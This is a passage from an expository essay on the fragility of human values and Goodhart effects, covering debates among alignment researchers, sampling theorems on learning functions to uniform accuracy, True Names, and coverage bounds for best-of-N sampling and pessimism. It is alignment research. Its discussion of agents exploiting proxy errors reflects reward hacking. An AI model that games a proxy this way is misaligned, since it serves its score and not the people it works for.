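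They prove that such an agent can do as badly as the worst point on the frontier, the set of outcomes where no attribute can rise without another falling. For example, an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The theorem shows that the right list of values is not enough, but because it allows any rates of exchange between them, however extreme, it doesn't show that slightly wrong weights are dangerous.

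Their finite model measures error by the share of states for which the agent's values differ from the human ones. If people regard no state as perfect, one wrong state can be enough for catastrophe, as with the railway switches. If they regard 50 states out of 1,024 as perfect, a proxy must be wrong about at least 51 before it is sure to lead to the worst state. No state can score above perfect, so the proxy must score all 50 perfect states too low and the worst state too high. By this measure, values are less fragile the more outcomes people would be completely happy with.

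### Grace's question and the search for a distance

In 2019 Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, asked how fragile value is. She doubted that even the smallest error in a description of what is good would lose everything. She noted that the usual illustrations feature someone who writes down a theory of value and forgets something like boredom or consciousness, and she compared this to describing a face and forgetting to say that it has nostrils. A machine-learning system's imperfect impression of a face would usually look much more like a face than one based on that description, and she guessed that learned values would likewise be closer to ours.

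Grace also questioned the assumption that one AI system takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If people can keep correcting AI systems, the outcome depends on how fast they correct them compared with how fast the systems gain influence. Even if somewhat wrong values became permanent, she thought the result might still be a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one. She saw these as empirical questions about the size of different effects.

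Wentworth wrote in the top-rated comment that her version oversimplified the argument, because nobody has said what "distance" means. Two outcomes that seem similar to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and vice versa. He thought human value might be robust to small changes measured in human concepts, but he was sure it is fragile under many mathematically simple distances. We don't know which distance is relevant or how to write it down.

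Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that machine learning seems good at learning distances. He argued that simple hand-written rules for vision or speech would also be fragile, yet learned systems handle both well. Wentworth answered that these systems learn whatever distance helps them predict, which need not be the human one, and that we couldn't tell whether it was. They eventually found that Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted something an engineer could verify beforehand, as with a bridge larger than any built before.

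Another commenter proposed testing Grace's comparison by finding the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and seeing whether it looks like a cat. The commenter then quoted research in which optimising an image to activate a network's neurons produced noise and high-frequency patterns. Grace's point about faces concerns typical outputs, and a system can do well on those even if its highest-scoring image is nonsense. This weakens the comparison for an agent that searches for the highest score.

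Wentworth later sketched a toy model of the kind of answer he wanted, though he said it had a very long list of problems. Near the best possible state of the world, u looks like the top of a hill, steep in some directions and almost flat in others. If the curvature in a given direction is λ, an agent at distance d from the top in that direction loses about ½λd² of utility. At a distance of 10, the loss is 1 if λ is 0.02 and 100 if λ is 2. In this model, value is fragile if the agent can stray in the steep directions and robust if constraints keep it to the flat ones.

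Even in this simple model, whether steep or flat directions are more dangerous depends on what "slightly wrong" means. If the error moves the optimum by a fixed distance, the agent loses more in the steep direction. If the proxy instead adds a small slope g in one direction, its peak lies g/λ away from the true one, and the loss is g²/(2λ). With g = 0.1, the agent loses 0.0025 in the steep direction and 0.25 in the flat one, because the same added slope moves the peak much further in the flat direction. The model also describes u only near its peak, whereas Yudkowsky's examples are about proxies whose highest-ranked future is far from that peak.

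### Does the way an agent optimises belong in the definition?

About a year after Grace's post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner reviewed it and argued that she and the commenters had left out something essential. He described fragility as how sensitive the value of the outcome is to changes in the motivations of whoever shapes the future, given how the rest of the system behaves. Two people could agree on the distance between two utility functions and still disagree about fragility, if one imagines a single powerful maximiser and the other imagines many systems that people keep correcting. He proposed splitting the dispute into three questions: which errors are harmful under a fixed method of optimisation, which methods cope well with a fixed set of errors, and which systems people will actually build. He also mentioned the version of the 2ε bound that applies to errors in reward at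 each step.

Wentworth defended leaving the agent out. He argued that a concept like fragility is useful if researchers can study it once and reuse the answer in many scenarios, and that asking "under which distances is value fragile?" makes this possible. Each scenario then determines which distance is relevant. If one AI system takes over, the relevant distance probably depends on which outcomes that system treats as similar. If competing companies run the world, outcomes might count as similar if they are equally profitable. He later suggested treating the options within the agent's reach as constraints, and asking when the best state according to the proxy is nearly best according to u. Turner said this was basically what he had in mind.

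Wentworth and Turner are each right about some distances. Wentworth's separation works very well for uniform error, because the same bound covers every set of options and needs only a simple correction for weaker optimisers. Turner's objection holds when error is measured by the share of states valued wrongly, since the harm done by the railway proxy depends on how hard the agent optimises. The loss from an error in a weight also depends on how far the agent can push the feature.

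### Two meanings of "slightly"

"Slightly" means different things in the 2ε bound and the fragility claim. The bound requires a small error at every available option, while Yudkowsky's examples involve a small change to a list of values, so the proof and the examples are compatible.

This compatibility creates a problem for defenders of fragility. If any short edit to a description counts as slight, it is easy to show that slight errors can be disastrous, since adding one minus sign is enough. But Carlsmith's version is about what happens "by default", so it depends on how often the errors in real proxies are disastrous. *Formalizing the fragility of values* conjectures that a non-trivial fraction of the approximations an AI system might really end up with would lead to catastrophe under a plausible amount of optimisation, and that a non-trivial fraction would lead to a good outcome.

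## Can a proxy be made accurate everywhere?

Suppose an agent has a million options, each worth between 0 and 1, and its proxy scores all but one of them correctly. The best correctly scored option is worth 0.95. The remaining option is worth 0, but the proxy scores it at 1. The average error is one millionth, and the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 0.001. Yet if the agent maximises the proxy, it chooses the worthless option and loses 0.95.

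Testing would probably miss the mistake. If a designer checks 1,000 options at random, she has a one in a thousand chance of including the bad one. She would have to check 950,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and every check before she found it would come out perfect. A problem can also have far more than a million options. The railway junction of Cross and colleagues would have more than a million settings with twenty switches and about 10^30 with a hundred.

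A designer who can't check every option therefore needs a reason to believe that what she learns from a few applies to the rest.

### What smoothness buys

The most natural reason is that similar options usually have similar utilities. Suppose we can measure the distance between options, and u and u′ each change by at most K per unit of distance. The designer tests enough options that none is farther than r from a tested one, and the proxy is within ε₀ of the true utility in every test. Take any option x, and let s be the nearest tested option. Then:

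- u′(x) and u′(s) differ by at most Kr, because x and s are at most r apart.
- u′(s) and u(s) differ by at most ε₀, because the designer tested s.
- u(s) and u(x) differ by at most Kr, because u obeys the same limit as u′.

Adding these up, the uniform error is at most ε₀ + 2Kr, and an agent that maximises the proxy loses at most twice that.

For example, suppose an agent chooses a dose of a drug between 0 and 100 milligrams, and each extra milligram changes the true utility and the proxy by at most 0.01 each. Testing the 50 odd-numbered doses leaves no dose more than 1 milligram from a tested one. If the proxy is within 0.01 of the true utility in each test, it is within 0.03 at every dose, and the agent loses at most 0.06 in true utility by maximizing the proxy. The proxy can't have a tall spike between two tested doses because it can't change that quickly.

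This bound leaves little room for improvement. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, survey what one can infer about a function from a limited number of samples. When the samples are exact and the function changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the best method takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest functions that fit the samples. Its largest possible error is r, and no other method can guarantee less. This is because a function that is 0 at every sample and rises with distance from the nearest one has the same samples as its negative, so any method must be wrong by at least r about one of the two. Krieg and Ullrich call this a "fooling function". They also show that the largest possible error of any proxy that fits the samples and obeys the same limit on its rate of change is at most twice that of the best method, which agrees with the 2Kr above.

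Knowing K is the harder problem. The designer can't work it out from her samples, because a function can change slowly across every tested option and still spike elsewhere. She has to assume that utility also changes slowly among options nobody has examined.

She also needs to know the true utilities of the options she tests, and usually she can learn these only by asking people. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, his 2022 essay about True Names, Wentworth describes a "Potemkin village world" that looks amazing to the people judging it but has nothing behind the facade. If people misjudge such a world, ε₀ is large however many options she tests.

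### Counting the samples

A dose is a single number, but most options worth worrying about differ in many ways. If each option has 100 features, each with a value from 0 to 1, we can define the distance between two options as their largest difference in any one feature. Testing an option then covers a cube around it with sides of length 2r. If r is 0.1, covering one feature takes five tests, covering two takes 25, and covering all 100 takes 5^100, or about 8 × 10^69. A computer that had tested a billion billion options every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36.

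Even this impossible number of tests wouldn't give a good guarantee. No two options are more than 1 apart, so if utilities run from 0 to 1, K must be at least 1. The bound on the uniform error is then at least 0.2, which allows a loss of 0.4. Reducing the bound to 0.02 would require an r of 0.01 and about 8 × 10^169 tests.

Choosing the tests more cleverly doesn't solve the problem. When K is 1 and there are d features, Krieg and Ullrich show that any method needs at least (1/(8ε))^d tests to guarantee an error of ε for every possible function. With 100 features and an ε of 0.01, that is about 5 × 10^109 tests. The same bound applies if the designer only wants the average error to be small, because in high dimensions almost every option is far from every test. A trillion tests with r at 0.1 would cover less than one part in 10^57 of the options.

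A proxy's average error is much easier to measure than to make small. If no error exceeds 1, the average error over n random tests is typically within about 1/√n of the true average, whatever the number of features. Ten thousand tests will usually give the average error to within about 0.01, but they reveal very little about the largest error, as the example with a million options shows.

Even if utility is much smoother than a limit on its slope requires, guaranteeing accuracy everywhere can take a huge number of samples. Krieg and Ullrich describe a result by Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski about functions whose values and partial derivatives of every order never exceed 1 in size. With 100 features, no method using fewer than 2^50 samples, about 1.1 quadrillion, can guarantee a uniform error below 1. Guessing 0 everywhere guarantees an error of at most 1 with no samples, so the first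 quadrillion samples don't improve the guarantee.

The proof again builds a fooling function. It groups the 100 features into 50 pairs and adds the two features in each pair. Multiplying the sums for any set of pairs gives a function, so there are 2^50 such functions. The proof then adds these functions together, each multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. Requiring the total to be 0 at one sample imposes one equation on the coefficients. If there are fewer than 2^50 samples, there are fewer equations than coefficients, so some combination is 0 at every sample without being 0 everywhere. After rescaling, its largest value is 1 and it meets the smoothness condition. Its negative also meets the condition and is 0 at every sample, so no method can distinguish the two using those samples.

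Krieg and Ullrich caution that smoothness can still help. Under a somewhat different definition of "infinitely smooth", the required number of samples grows much more slowly. But they think assumptions about a function's structure are often more useful than assumptions about its smoothness.

### Learning a network from its outputs

A designer might know much more than how smooth the true function is. For example, she might know that it is a neural network of a particular size. In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) asked how many samples it takes to learn such a function accurately everywhere.

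Their networks consist of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. Every layer except the last then replaces negative results with 0, an operation called ReLU, before passing the results to the next layer. The learner knows the number of layers L, their maximum width and a limit c on the size of the coefficients (the weights and constants). She can ask for the network's exact output at any m points, and she wants a proxy within ε of the network at every possible input.

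Berner and colleagues proved that the number of samples she needs grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^d, where d is the number of inputs. Halving the error therefore multiplies their lower bound by 2^d. For an ε of 1/1024, layers up to 3d wide and coefficients between −c and c, she needs at least

m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)).

The example network has 15 inputs, seven layers and coefficients of at most 2. It has only about 11,000 coefficients, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI, but the formula gives about 10^160 samples, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

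The proof uses networks that output 0 everywhere except for a narrow bump. If we divide the input space into at least twice as many cells as there are samples, at least half the cells contain no sample. A network whose bump lies inside one of these empty cells outputs 0 at every sample. The learner can rule out a bump higher than ε only when the empty cells are too small to contain one, given how steep the networks can be.

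This is also why it doesn't help to choose samples adaptively, using earlier answers to decide where to look next, as in active learning. While all the answers are 0, they give the learner no reason to prefer one unexamined cell to another. Similarly, if the restaurant visitor tried fifty of the hundred restaurants and found every rating correct, she still wouldn't know which of the other fifty had the faulty rating. Choosing at random doesn't help either, since any set of m samples misses at least half the possible bumps.

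The number of samples in the example is huge largely because the networks can be so steep. With coefficients as large as 2 in every layer, a small change in the input can cause an enormous change in the output. If the squares of the weights in each layer instead add up to at most 4, and the squares of the constants do too, the general formula of Berner and colleagues gives about 7 × 10^15 samples for the same accuracy. For an ε of 0.02 it gives less than one sample, so it doesn't rule out learning such networks easily to that accuracy. Berner and colleagues note that with strong limits of this kind, the exponential growth appears only when ε is very small.

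They also proved an upper bound, using a learner that ignores the fact that the function is a network. It uses only the limit on the function's steepness to fill in each gap from nearby samples, and it also needs a number of samples proportional to (1/ε)^d. The upper and lower bounds are far apart in high dimensions, but they agree on how the number of samples depends on ε. As the required accuracy increases, knowing that the function is a network doesn't let the learner avoid the exponential growth it would face if it knew only the limit on steepness.

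### What happens in ordinary training

A gap between average and largest error also appears when researchers train networks in the usual way. Berner and colleagues trained one on 1,000 random samples of the one-input function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, about 68 times as big. The function stays between −1 and about 2.1, so the largest error was at least 6 per cent of its range. By the 2ε bound, an agent that maximises the learned function loses at most 0.38, which isn't a disaster. But nobody could tell from the average error that the loss could be so large.

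They also ran 8,640 experiments in which "student" networks learned to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with one or three inputs, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest errors were clearly larger than the average errors. In one case they examined closely, the largest error was about 11 times the average because the teacher had spikes that fell between the samples. With a single input, the largest error seemed to stop shrinking as the number of samples grew.

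In that experiment and in the proof, the spikes are in the true function and missing from the learned one. An agent that misses an upward spike loses an opportunity, but it still gets about as much utility as its proxy predicted, provided the proxy is accurate at the option it chooses. A downward spike is more dangerous because the agent may choose an option there if the surrounding region has a high proxy score.

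The theorem doesn't show how often these errors would lead an agent to choose badly, because the loss depends only on the errors at the chosen option and the best one.

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case result. Every learning method learns at least one network in the class badly, but they leave open whether typical networks are also hard to learn. Their proof covers only ReLU networks, and it assumes that the learner knows nothing about the function beyond the architecture and the limits on its coefficients. Even so, the learner in the theorem has some advantages over someone trying to learn human values, because she knows what kind of function she is looking for and every answer she gets is exactly right.

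### Can better networks remove the limit?

Earlier work had already shown that the limits of the networks can't fully explain the problem, so better networks alone won't solve it. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) considered functions that networks can approximate with an error that shrinks rapidly as the network grows. They proved that guaranteeing a uniform error of ε on all such functions still takes on the order of (1/ε)^d samples or more, no matter how rapidly the approximation improves. If there is no limit on the number of layers, the guaranteed error doesn't shrink at even a polynomial rate as the number of samples grows.

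The "gap" in the title is the difference between the accuracy a good network could achieve and the accuracy a learner can guarantee from samples. Polynomials don't have this gap. Grohs and Voigtlaender found a much milder limit for average error, measured by the root mean square. This error can shrink at a rate close to 1/√m, where m is the number of samples, regardless of the number of input variables. They concluded that learning from samples alone is unsuitable when people need high uniform accuracy and know only that some network approximates the function well.

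Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) strengthened these results in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*. They tightened the limits for several kinds of average error and extended the analysis to systems whose inputs are themselves functions, such as a weather model that takes in a map of the temperature at every point in a region. For the systems they studied, a learner can't guarantee a uniform error bound of the form C/N^β from N samples, whatever fixed C and β above 0 are chosen. They attribute the limit to how much information a finite sample contains, so a larger network doesn't remove it.

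The theorem seems relevant to value fragility, since a full description of a possible future would look more like a map than a list of 15 numbers. But it concerns guarantees for a whole class of functions. If human values depend on only a few features of that map, or depend on its features in some regular way, they may be much easier to learn than the worst function in the class.

### What known structure can do

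Knowing a function's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples a learner needs. The simplest case Berner and colleagues mention is a polynomial in one variable. Three exact samples determine a quadratic completely, so a learner who knows that the function is quadratic can predict its value at any distance from the samples.

A similar assumption would make the 100-feature problem easy. Suppose u is a sum of 100 terms, one for each feature, and each term has a slope no steeper than 0.01 as its feature goes from 0 to 1. The designer picks five levels for each feature, so that no value is more than 0.1 from a level. She tests one baseline option, then changes one feature at a time to each of its four other levels, for a total of 401 tests. If the tests are exact, she knows each term's effect to within 0.001, and adding up the effects gives u to within 0.1 for every option. Without the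 assumption that u is a sum, she would need 5^100 tests to cover the whole space and guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

Yudkowsky's thought experiments suggest that the things humans value depend on one another. If the worth of a future were a sum of a hundred small terms, a mind that ignored one of them would lose very little. But on his view, the worth of a discovery or a friendship depends on whether someone is there to experience it and whether it has already happened a billion times. A designer who assumed that the features add up would get these cases wrong.

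*Sampling and entropy numbers in the uniform norm* (Ullrich, 2025) gives a more general result on when compact structure makes a function easy to learn. It compares sampling a function with receiving an n-bit message about it from somebody who knows the function, using a code agreed on beforehand. Ullrich proved that for some classes of function, n samples at well-chosen points can guarantee a uniform error at most n + 1 times the best guarantee from n bits. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe any function in the class to within a millionth, then 1,000 samples are enough to approximate it to within about a thousandth.

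The class must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in it also belongs to it. Ullrich points out that without this condition the result can fail badly. Networks of a fixed size don't generally meet it, because representing the average of two networks usually requires a larger network. This helps explain how 10^160 samples can be necessary to learn a network with 11,000 coefficients. The coefficients would fit in a short message, but you can't work them out efficiently by sampling the network's outputs.

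Human values might therefore have a short description that nobody could recover from examples alone. Whether we can find a proxy that is accurate everywhere depends on what else we know about those values.

### Wentworth's hope for True Names

Wentworth proposes looking for that extra knowledge in mathematics. He calls the definitions he hopes to find True Names, meaning definitions that still hold under strong optimisation. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he presents this search as one way to explain why some AI alignment researchers study abstract questions, such as what it means for a system to have a goal.

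He contrasts this with the story of a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones, and when they switched to total weight, it made big lumps of steel. Both measures correlate with usefulness when nobody is exploiting them, but neither defines it.

In his example of electronic equipment that leaks secrets by radio, zero correlation is a similarly poor measure, because correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose a signal inside the device is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio transmits its square. The correlation is zero because the contributions from −1 and 1 cancel out, so an engineer who tested only for correlation would approve the device. But an adversary who receives a 0 knows for certain that the internal signal is 0.

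Mutual information compares how often each pair of internal and radio signals occurs together with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. For signals x and y, it is the average of

log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where p stands for probability. This is zero only if p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y) for every pair, in which case receiving y never changes the probability of x. The guarantee therefore covers every way of analysing the radio signal on its own, and the engineer doesn't have to list the methods or test any of them.

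An engineer can still limit what every adversary can learn if the mutual information is slightly above zero. If it is at most I (using natural logarithms), Pinsker's inequality implies that the radio signal improves an adversary's chance of guessing the internal signal by at most √(I/2). For I = 0.0002, the improvement is at most one percentage point.

Wentworth admits that people sometimes find robust solutions without the mathematics. Markets and reputations gave us good nails long before economists formally modeled either, and the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key, seemed secure before anyone could prove it. But people also repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong by accident, often with disastrous results. A proof shows which conditions matter. The one-time pad, for instance, requires a fresh key for each message, because anyone who intercepts two messages encrypted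 with the same key can combine them to cancel out the key.

Finding a True Name for human values would be one way to solve the alignment problem as Wentworth describes it. He also suggests looking for a "pointer" that a system could use to work out those values, much as a competitive market determines what a nail is worth without anyone defining a good nail. Other candidates are formulations of "do what I mean" or of corrigibility, roughly an AI system's tendency to let people correct it.

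### Can anyone confirm it from the outside?

TLW, the commenter who objected that nobody could confirm zero mutual information in a real device, gave an example with two fair coins. If each is tossed three times, both may come up heads, heads, tails. The coins are independent, but the mutual information estimated from these tosses is about 0.92 bits because the results matched every time. More tosses would lower the estimate, but no finite number would show that the true value is exactly zero.

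TLW then made a broader argument about black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs we can observe but whose inner workings we can't. Any finite record of inputs and outputs could have come from different machines that will behave differently later. TLW argued that this applies to every physical system, since we know the laws of physics only from a finite number of observations. The same logic applies to a fooling function, which matches the true function at every sample but differs from it elsewhere.

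One commenter replied that when engineers specify zero, they mean zero within some tolerance, and that a thick enough lead wall will reduce a radio signal below any tolerance they are likely to need. Engineers also know how their hardware works, so they don't treat it as a black box, although they allow for parts that fail. The commenter limited this argument to cases without an intelligent and resourceful adversary, and admitted that an extremely capable AI system would be a much harder test.

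Wentworth compares this to writing programs that avoid infinite loops. A programmer can write a loop that counts down from ten and prove that it stops, because she designs the program to make the proof easy. Similarly, engineers can build a device whose design makes a leak impossible, given certain assumptions about how its parts behave. They don't need a method that can measure the mutual information of any device.

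Those assumptions can still fail. A commenter who largely agreed with Wentworth distinguished between overlooking a way to exploit a known signal and overlooking a signal altogether, such as the vibrations of the machine. Mutual information protects against the first mistake, but not the second unless the engineer knows about the vibrations. Another commenter found a gap in the example. Suppose a secret bit is 0 or 1, the radio sends a random bit, and the device uses extra electricity exactly when the two differ. The radio signal and the electricity use each have zero mutual information with the secret, but an adversary who observes both can work out the secret with certainty.

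The engineer can fix this by requiring zero mutual information between the secret and everything the adversary observes, taken together. The concept still applies, but whether an adversary would learn nothing via the radio depends on what else the adversary knows. This supports Wentworth's view that precise formulations help, since the commenter could identify exactly which condition was missing. It also shows how easily someone can apply the right formula to the wrong quantities.

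TLW is right that observations alone can't guarantee accuracy everywhere, and the sampling theorems show how bad the problem can get even when the learner knows the function's architecture. But this doesn't refute Wentworth, whose proposal relies on knowing how a system works. Mutual information has a formulation that remains accurate under strong optimisation, so not every proxy must eventually fail. This is much weaker evidence that human values have such a formulation or that anyone will find it.

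Bounding the uniform error requires knowledge of both u and u′. Engineers can inspect the proxy. If it is a neural network, they can use the sizes of its weights to calculate a limit on how steep it can be, as Berner and colleagues do in proving their upper bound, and they can redesign the network to lower that limit. But they can't redesign human values, and at present they learn about them mainly from a finite, error-prone sample of what people say and do. Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that anything that satisfies the formula also has the other properties people expect of the concept. His essay doesn't offer a formula for human values that could be tested this way.

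## How much can be lost when a proxy is accurate only on familiar options?

A designer who can't make a proxy accurate everywhere may still make it accurate on average over the options in her training data. The 2ε bound is then little help, because it is based on the largest error, which may be enormous. A weaker bound holds, and it depends on how far the agent's choices depart from the training data.

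### A bound that depends on coverage

Suppose the training options come from a reference distribution in which option x has probability p(x), and the agent chooses x with probability q(x). The agent's coverage coefficient is

C = Σ q(x)²/p(x),

where the sum runs over all options. This is the average, over the agent's choices, of the ratio q(x)/p(x), which tells us how many times likelier the agent is to choose an option than the reference distribution is to produce it. An agent that copies the reference distribution has a coefficient of 1. An agent that always chooses the same option has a coefficient of 100 if that option makes up 1 per cent of the reference distribution, and 10,000 if it makes up 0.01 per cent.

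Write η for the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference distribution, so that η² is the mean squared error there. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum you get by multiplying two lists of numbers term by term and adding up the products. The sum is at most the square root of one list's total of squares times the square root of the other's. If one list contains q(x)/√p(x) and the other contains √p(x) times the size of the error e(x), then

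Σ q(x)|e(x)| ≤ √(Σ q(x)²/p(x)) × √(Σ p(x)e(x)²) = η√C.

The left-hand side is the average size of the proxy's error over the agent's own choices. With η = 0.01, a coefficient of 100 allows an average error of 0.1, and a coefficient of 10,000 allows an error of 1, which is the whole range if utilities run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agent considers only policies with a coefficient of at most C, and picks the one with the highest average proxy score. The proxy may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best policy in that set, each by at most η√C, so the agent loses at most 2η√C compared with the best one. This is the original bound with η√C in place of ε.

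When the agent chose the one wrongly scored option in a million, η was 0.001 and √C was 1,000, so the limit on the error was 1. The proxy's error was exactly 1, which means the limit can't be smaller in general. If the proxy had instead underrated a mediocre option by the same amount, η would have been the same but the agent would have lost nothing, so C and η limit the loss without determining it.

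The inequality also limits the error at any single option to η/√p(x). With η = 0.01, the proxy's error on an option that makes up 1 per cent of the reference distribution is at most 0.1. This partly supports Wentworth's claim that Goodhart problems come from unfamiliar options, because if the mean squared error is small enough, the proxy's error can be large only on options that are rare in the reference distribution.

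If the agent chooses an option that never occurs in the reference distribution, C is infinite. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a paper on learning rewards, notes that a bound of this kind is then vacuous. The proxy may still be right about such an option, but its accuracy on the data does not guarantee this.

### Best-of-N sampling

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses coverage to study best-of-N sampling, a common way of getting better answers from a language model. The method draws N responses to a prompt from the language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The reference distribution is the language model's probability distribution over possible responses to the prompt, and the proxy is the reward model, often a network trained on human preferences. A larger N optimises the proxy more strongly.

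Huang and colleagues first proved a limit on every method of using the samples and scores. For any coefficient C from 16 up to the largest the language model allows, there is a case in which the method loses at least η√C/4 compared with some policy whose coefficient is at most C. With η = 0.01 and C = 10,000, the loss is at least 0.25. A better selection rule therefore can't remove the dependence on coverage, and can at best reduce the 2η√C bound above to an eighth of its size.

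They then compared best-of-N with a good policy whose coefficient is C. If rewards run from 0 to R and N is large enough, the loss is at most a constant times

R·C·ln(R/η)/N + η√N.

The part that shrinks with N is the loss from searching too little. If the good policy relies on responses that the language model rarely produces, a small sample may not contain one. Relying on the proxy causes the part that grows with N. A response has N chances to enter the sample, so best-of-N can make it at most N times as likely as it was under the language model. The coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives η√N.

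Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, η is 0.01, C is 10 and the unspecified constant is 1. With 50 samples, the search part of the bound is about 0.92 and the proxy part is about 0.07. The total is lowest at about 440 samples, where the two parts are 0.10 and 0.21. With 10,000 samples, the search part is almost 0, but the proxy part is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A bound that grows with N doesn't prove that the loss grows, so Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which it does. For any sufficiently large N, they found a case where best-of-N loses about η√N, apart from logarithmic factors, even though a policy with a small coefficient does well. The construction uses responses that the reward model misjudges and the language model rarely produces, so they matter only once N is large enough for them to appear among the samples.

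Choosing N well doesn't fully solve the problem either. For every N, there is a case where best-of-N loses on the order of η^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms, while a better method would lose only on the order of η. If η is one in a million, η^(2/3) is one in ten thousand, a hundred times as much. But best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal if every response is at most a moderate number of times as likely under the good policy as under the language model. This condition is stronger than a small C, which limits only the average of these ratios.

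### Pessimism

Best-of-N has one setting, N, which controls both how widely it searches and how much it relies on the proxy. Huang and colleagues separated the two by penalising departures from the reference distribution, using the chi-squared divergence, χ², which in its usual form equals C − 1. Their agent chooses the policy with the highest average proxy score minus β(C − 1)/2, where a larger β makes the agent more cautious. Researchers call this approach pessimism because the agent acts as if the proxy overrates unfamiliar options.

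A short argument shows why it works. Write Ĉ for the coefficient of the policy the agent chooses and C for that of any policy we want to compare it with. Then:

- The chosen policy's true value is at least its proxy score minus η√Ĉ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound.
- η√Ĉ is at most βĈ/2 + η²/(2β), because the square of √(βĈ) − η/√β can't be negative.
- The chosen policy's proxy score minus βĈ/2 is at least the other policy's proxy score minus βC/2, because the agent preferred it.
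- The other policy's proxy score is at least its true value minus η√C.

Together these give a loss of at most η√C + βC/2 + η²/(2β), which is the bound of Huang and colleagues with the constants filled in. Setting β = η/√C reduces it to 2η√C. The coefficient of the agent's own choice does not appear in the bound because the penalty already covers the most the proxy could have overrated that choice.

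For example, let η be 0.01 and β be 0.001. An option that makes up a millionth of the reference distribution incurs a penalty of about 500, so no proxy score between 0 and 1 can make it worth choosing. The agent loses at most 0.2 compared with a policy whose coefficient is 100, and it does at most about 0.06 worse than drawing an option at random from the reference distribution. If that distribution represents the status quo, what Neth calls actual proxy loss is also at most about 0.06.

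The guarantee is much weaker if the best option is unfamiliar. If the language model would produce the best response once in ten billion draws, C is ten billion and the bound 2η√C is 2,000, which is uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1. Pessimism about unfamiliar options protects the agent from disasters, but it may also make the agent miss good opportunities.

The policy that solves this problem multiplies the probability of each response by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ, and chooses λ so that the new probabilities add up to one. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, uses N sampled responses to estimate λ. It then goes through the samples, accepting each with a probability that rises with its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts.

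Developers of language models more often penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of q(x)/p(x) over the agent's choices. With that penalty, the multiplier is proportional to e^(score/β), so a high score can raise a response's probability exponentially. Cross and colleagues use the same optimiser, with optimising power k = 1/β. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in some cases no choice of β achieves the 2η√C guarantee, even up to a constant factor.

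With the chi-squared penalty, the guarantee doesn't worsen with N once N is large enough. Actual performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. The best β depends on η and C, which a designer usually doesn't know.

### Grade-school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of short math word problems for schoolchildren. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used several small language models from 2023 and 2024 and four reward models of increasing size, starting with OASST. For each problem they generated about 20,000 responses, then repeatedly sampled from these to simulate best-of-N.

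With OASST, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the score of the chosen response kept rising. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy at N = 8,192, relative to the language model's accuracy when it answers once. For example, +10 would mean a rise from 50 per cent to 55 per cent.

| Reward model | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism |
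|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first answer. Pessimism prevented this loss, although its gain for Phi-3-Mini was too small to distinguish from zero. On MATH, a harder set of problems, best-of-N with OASST lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 20 per cent, while pessimism raised it by 10 per cent.

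The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used the best β they found but kept N fixed at 8,192. When they also chose N well, the two methods did about equally well. They think this is because each answer was either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that best-of-N will be nearly optimal.

With the two better reward models, even 8,192 samples did no visible harm, and pessimism sometimes produced smaller gains than best-of-N. With ARMO-RM, Mistral-7B gained 64 per cent using best-of-N but only 53 per cent using pessimism. Huang and colleagues found that, on one problem, ARMO-RM scored the highest-scoring wrong answer below the highest-scoring correct ones, so a large enough sample would always yield a correct answer. They concluded that their assumptions may sometimes be too pessimistic.

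### How typical are the worst cases?

The lower bounds prove that a proxy with a small average error can lead to a large loss, but they don't establish how often this happens. That depends on which responses the proxy misjudges. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response by N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of responses that score lower. With N = 100, a response that outscores 99.9 per cent of the others becomes about 90 times as likely. One that outscores 90 per cent of them becomes about 300 times less likely, so even if the proxy has overrated it considerably, the effect is small.

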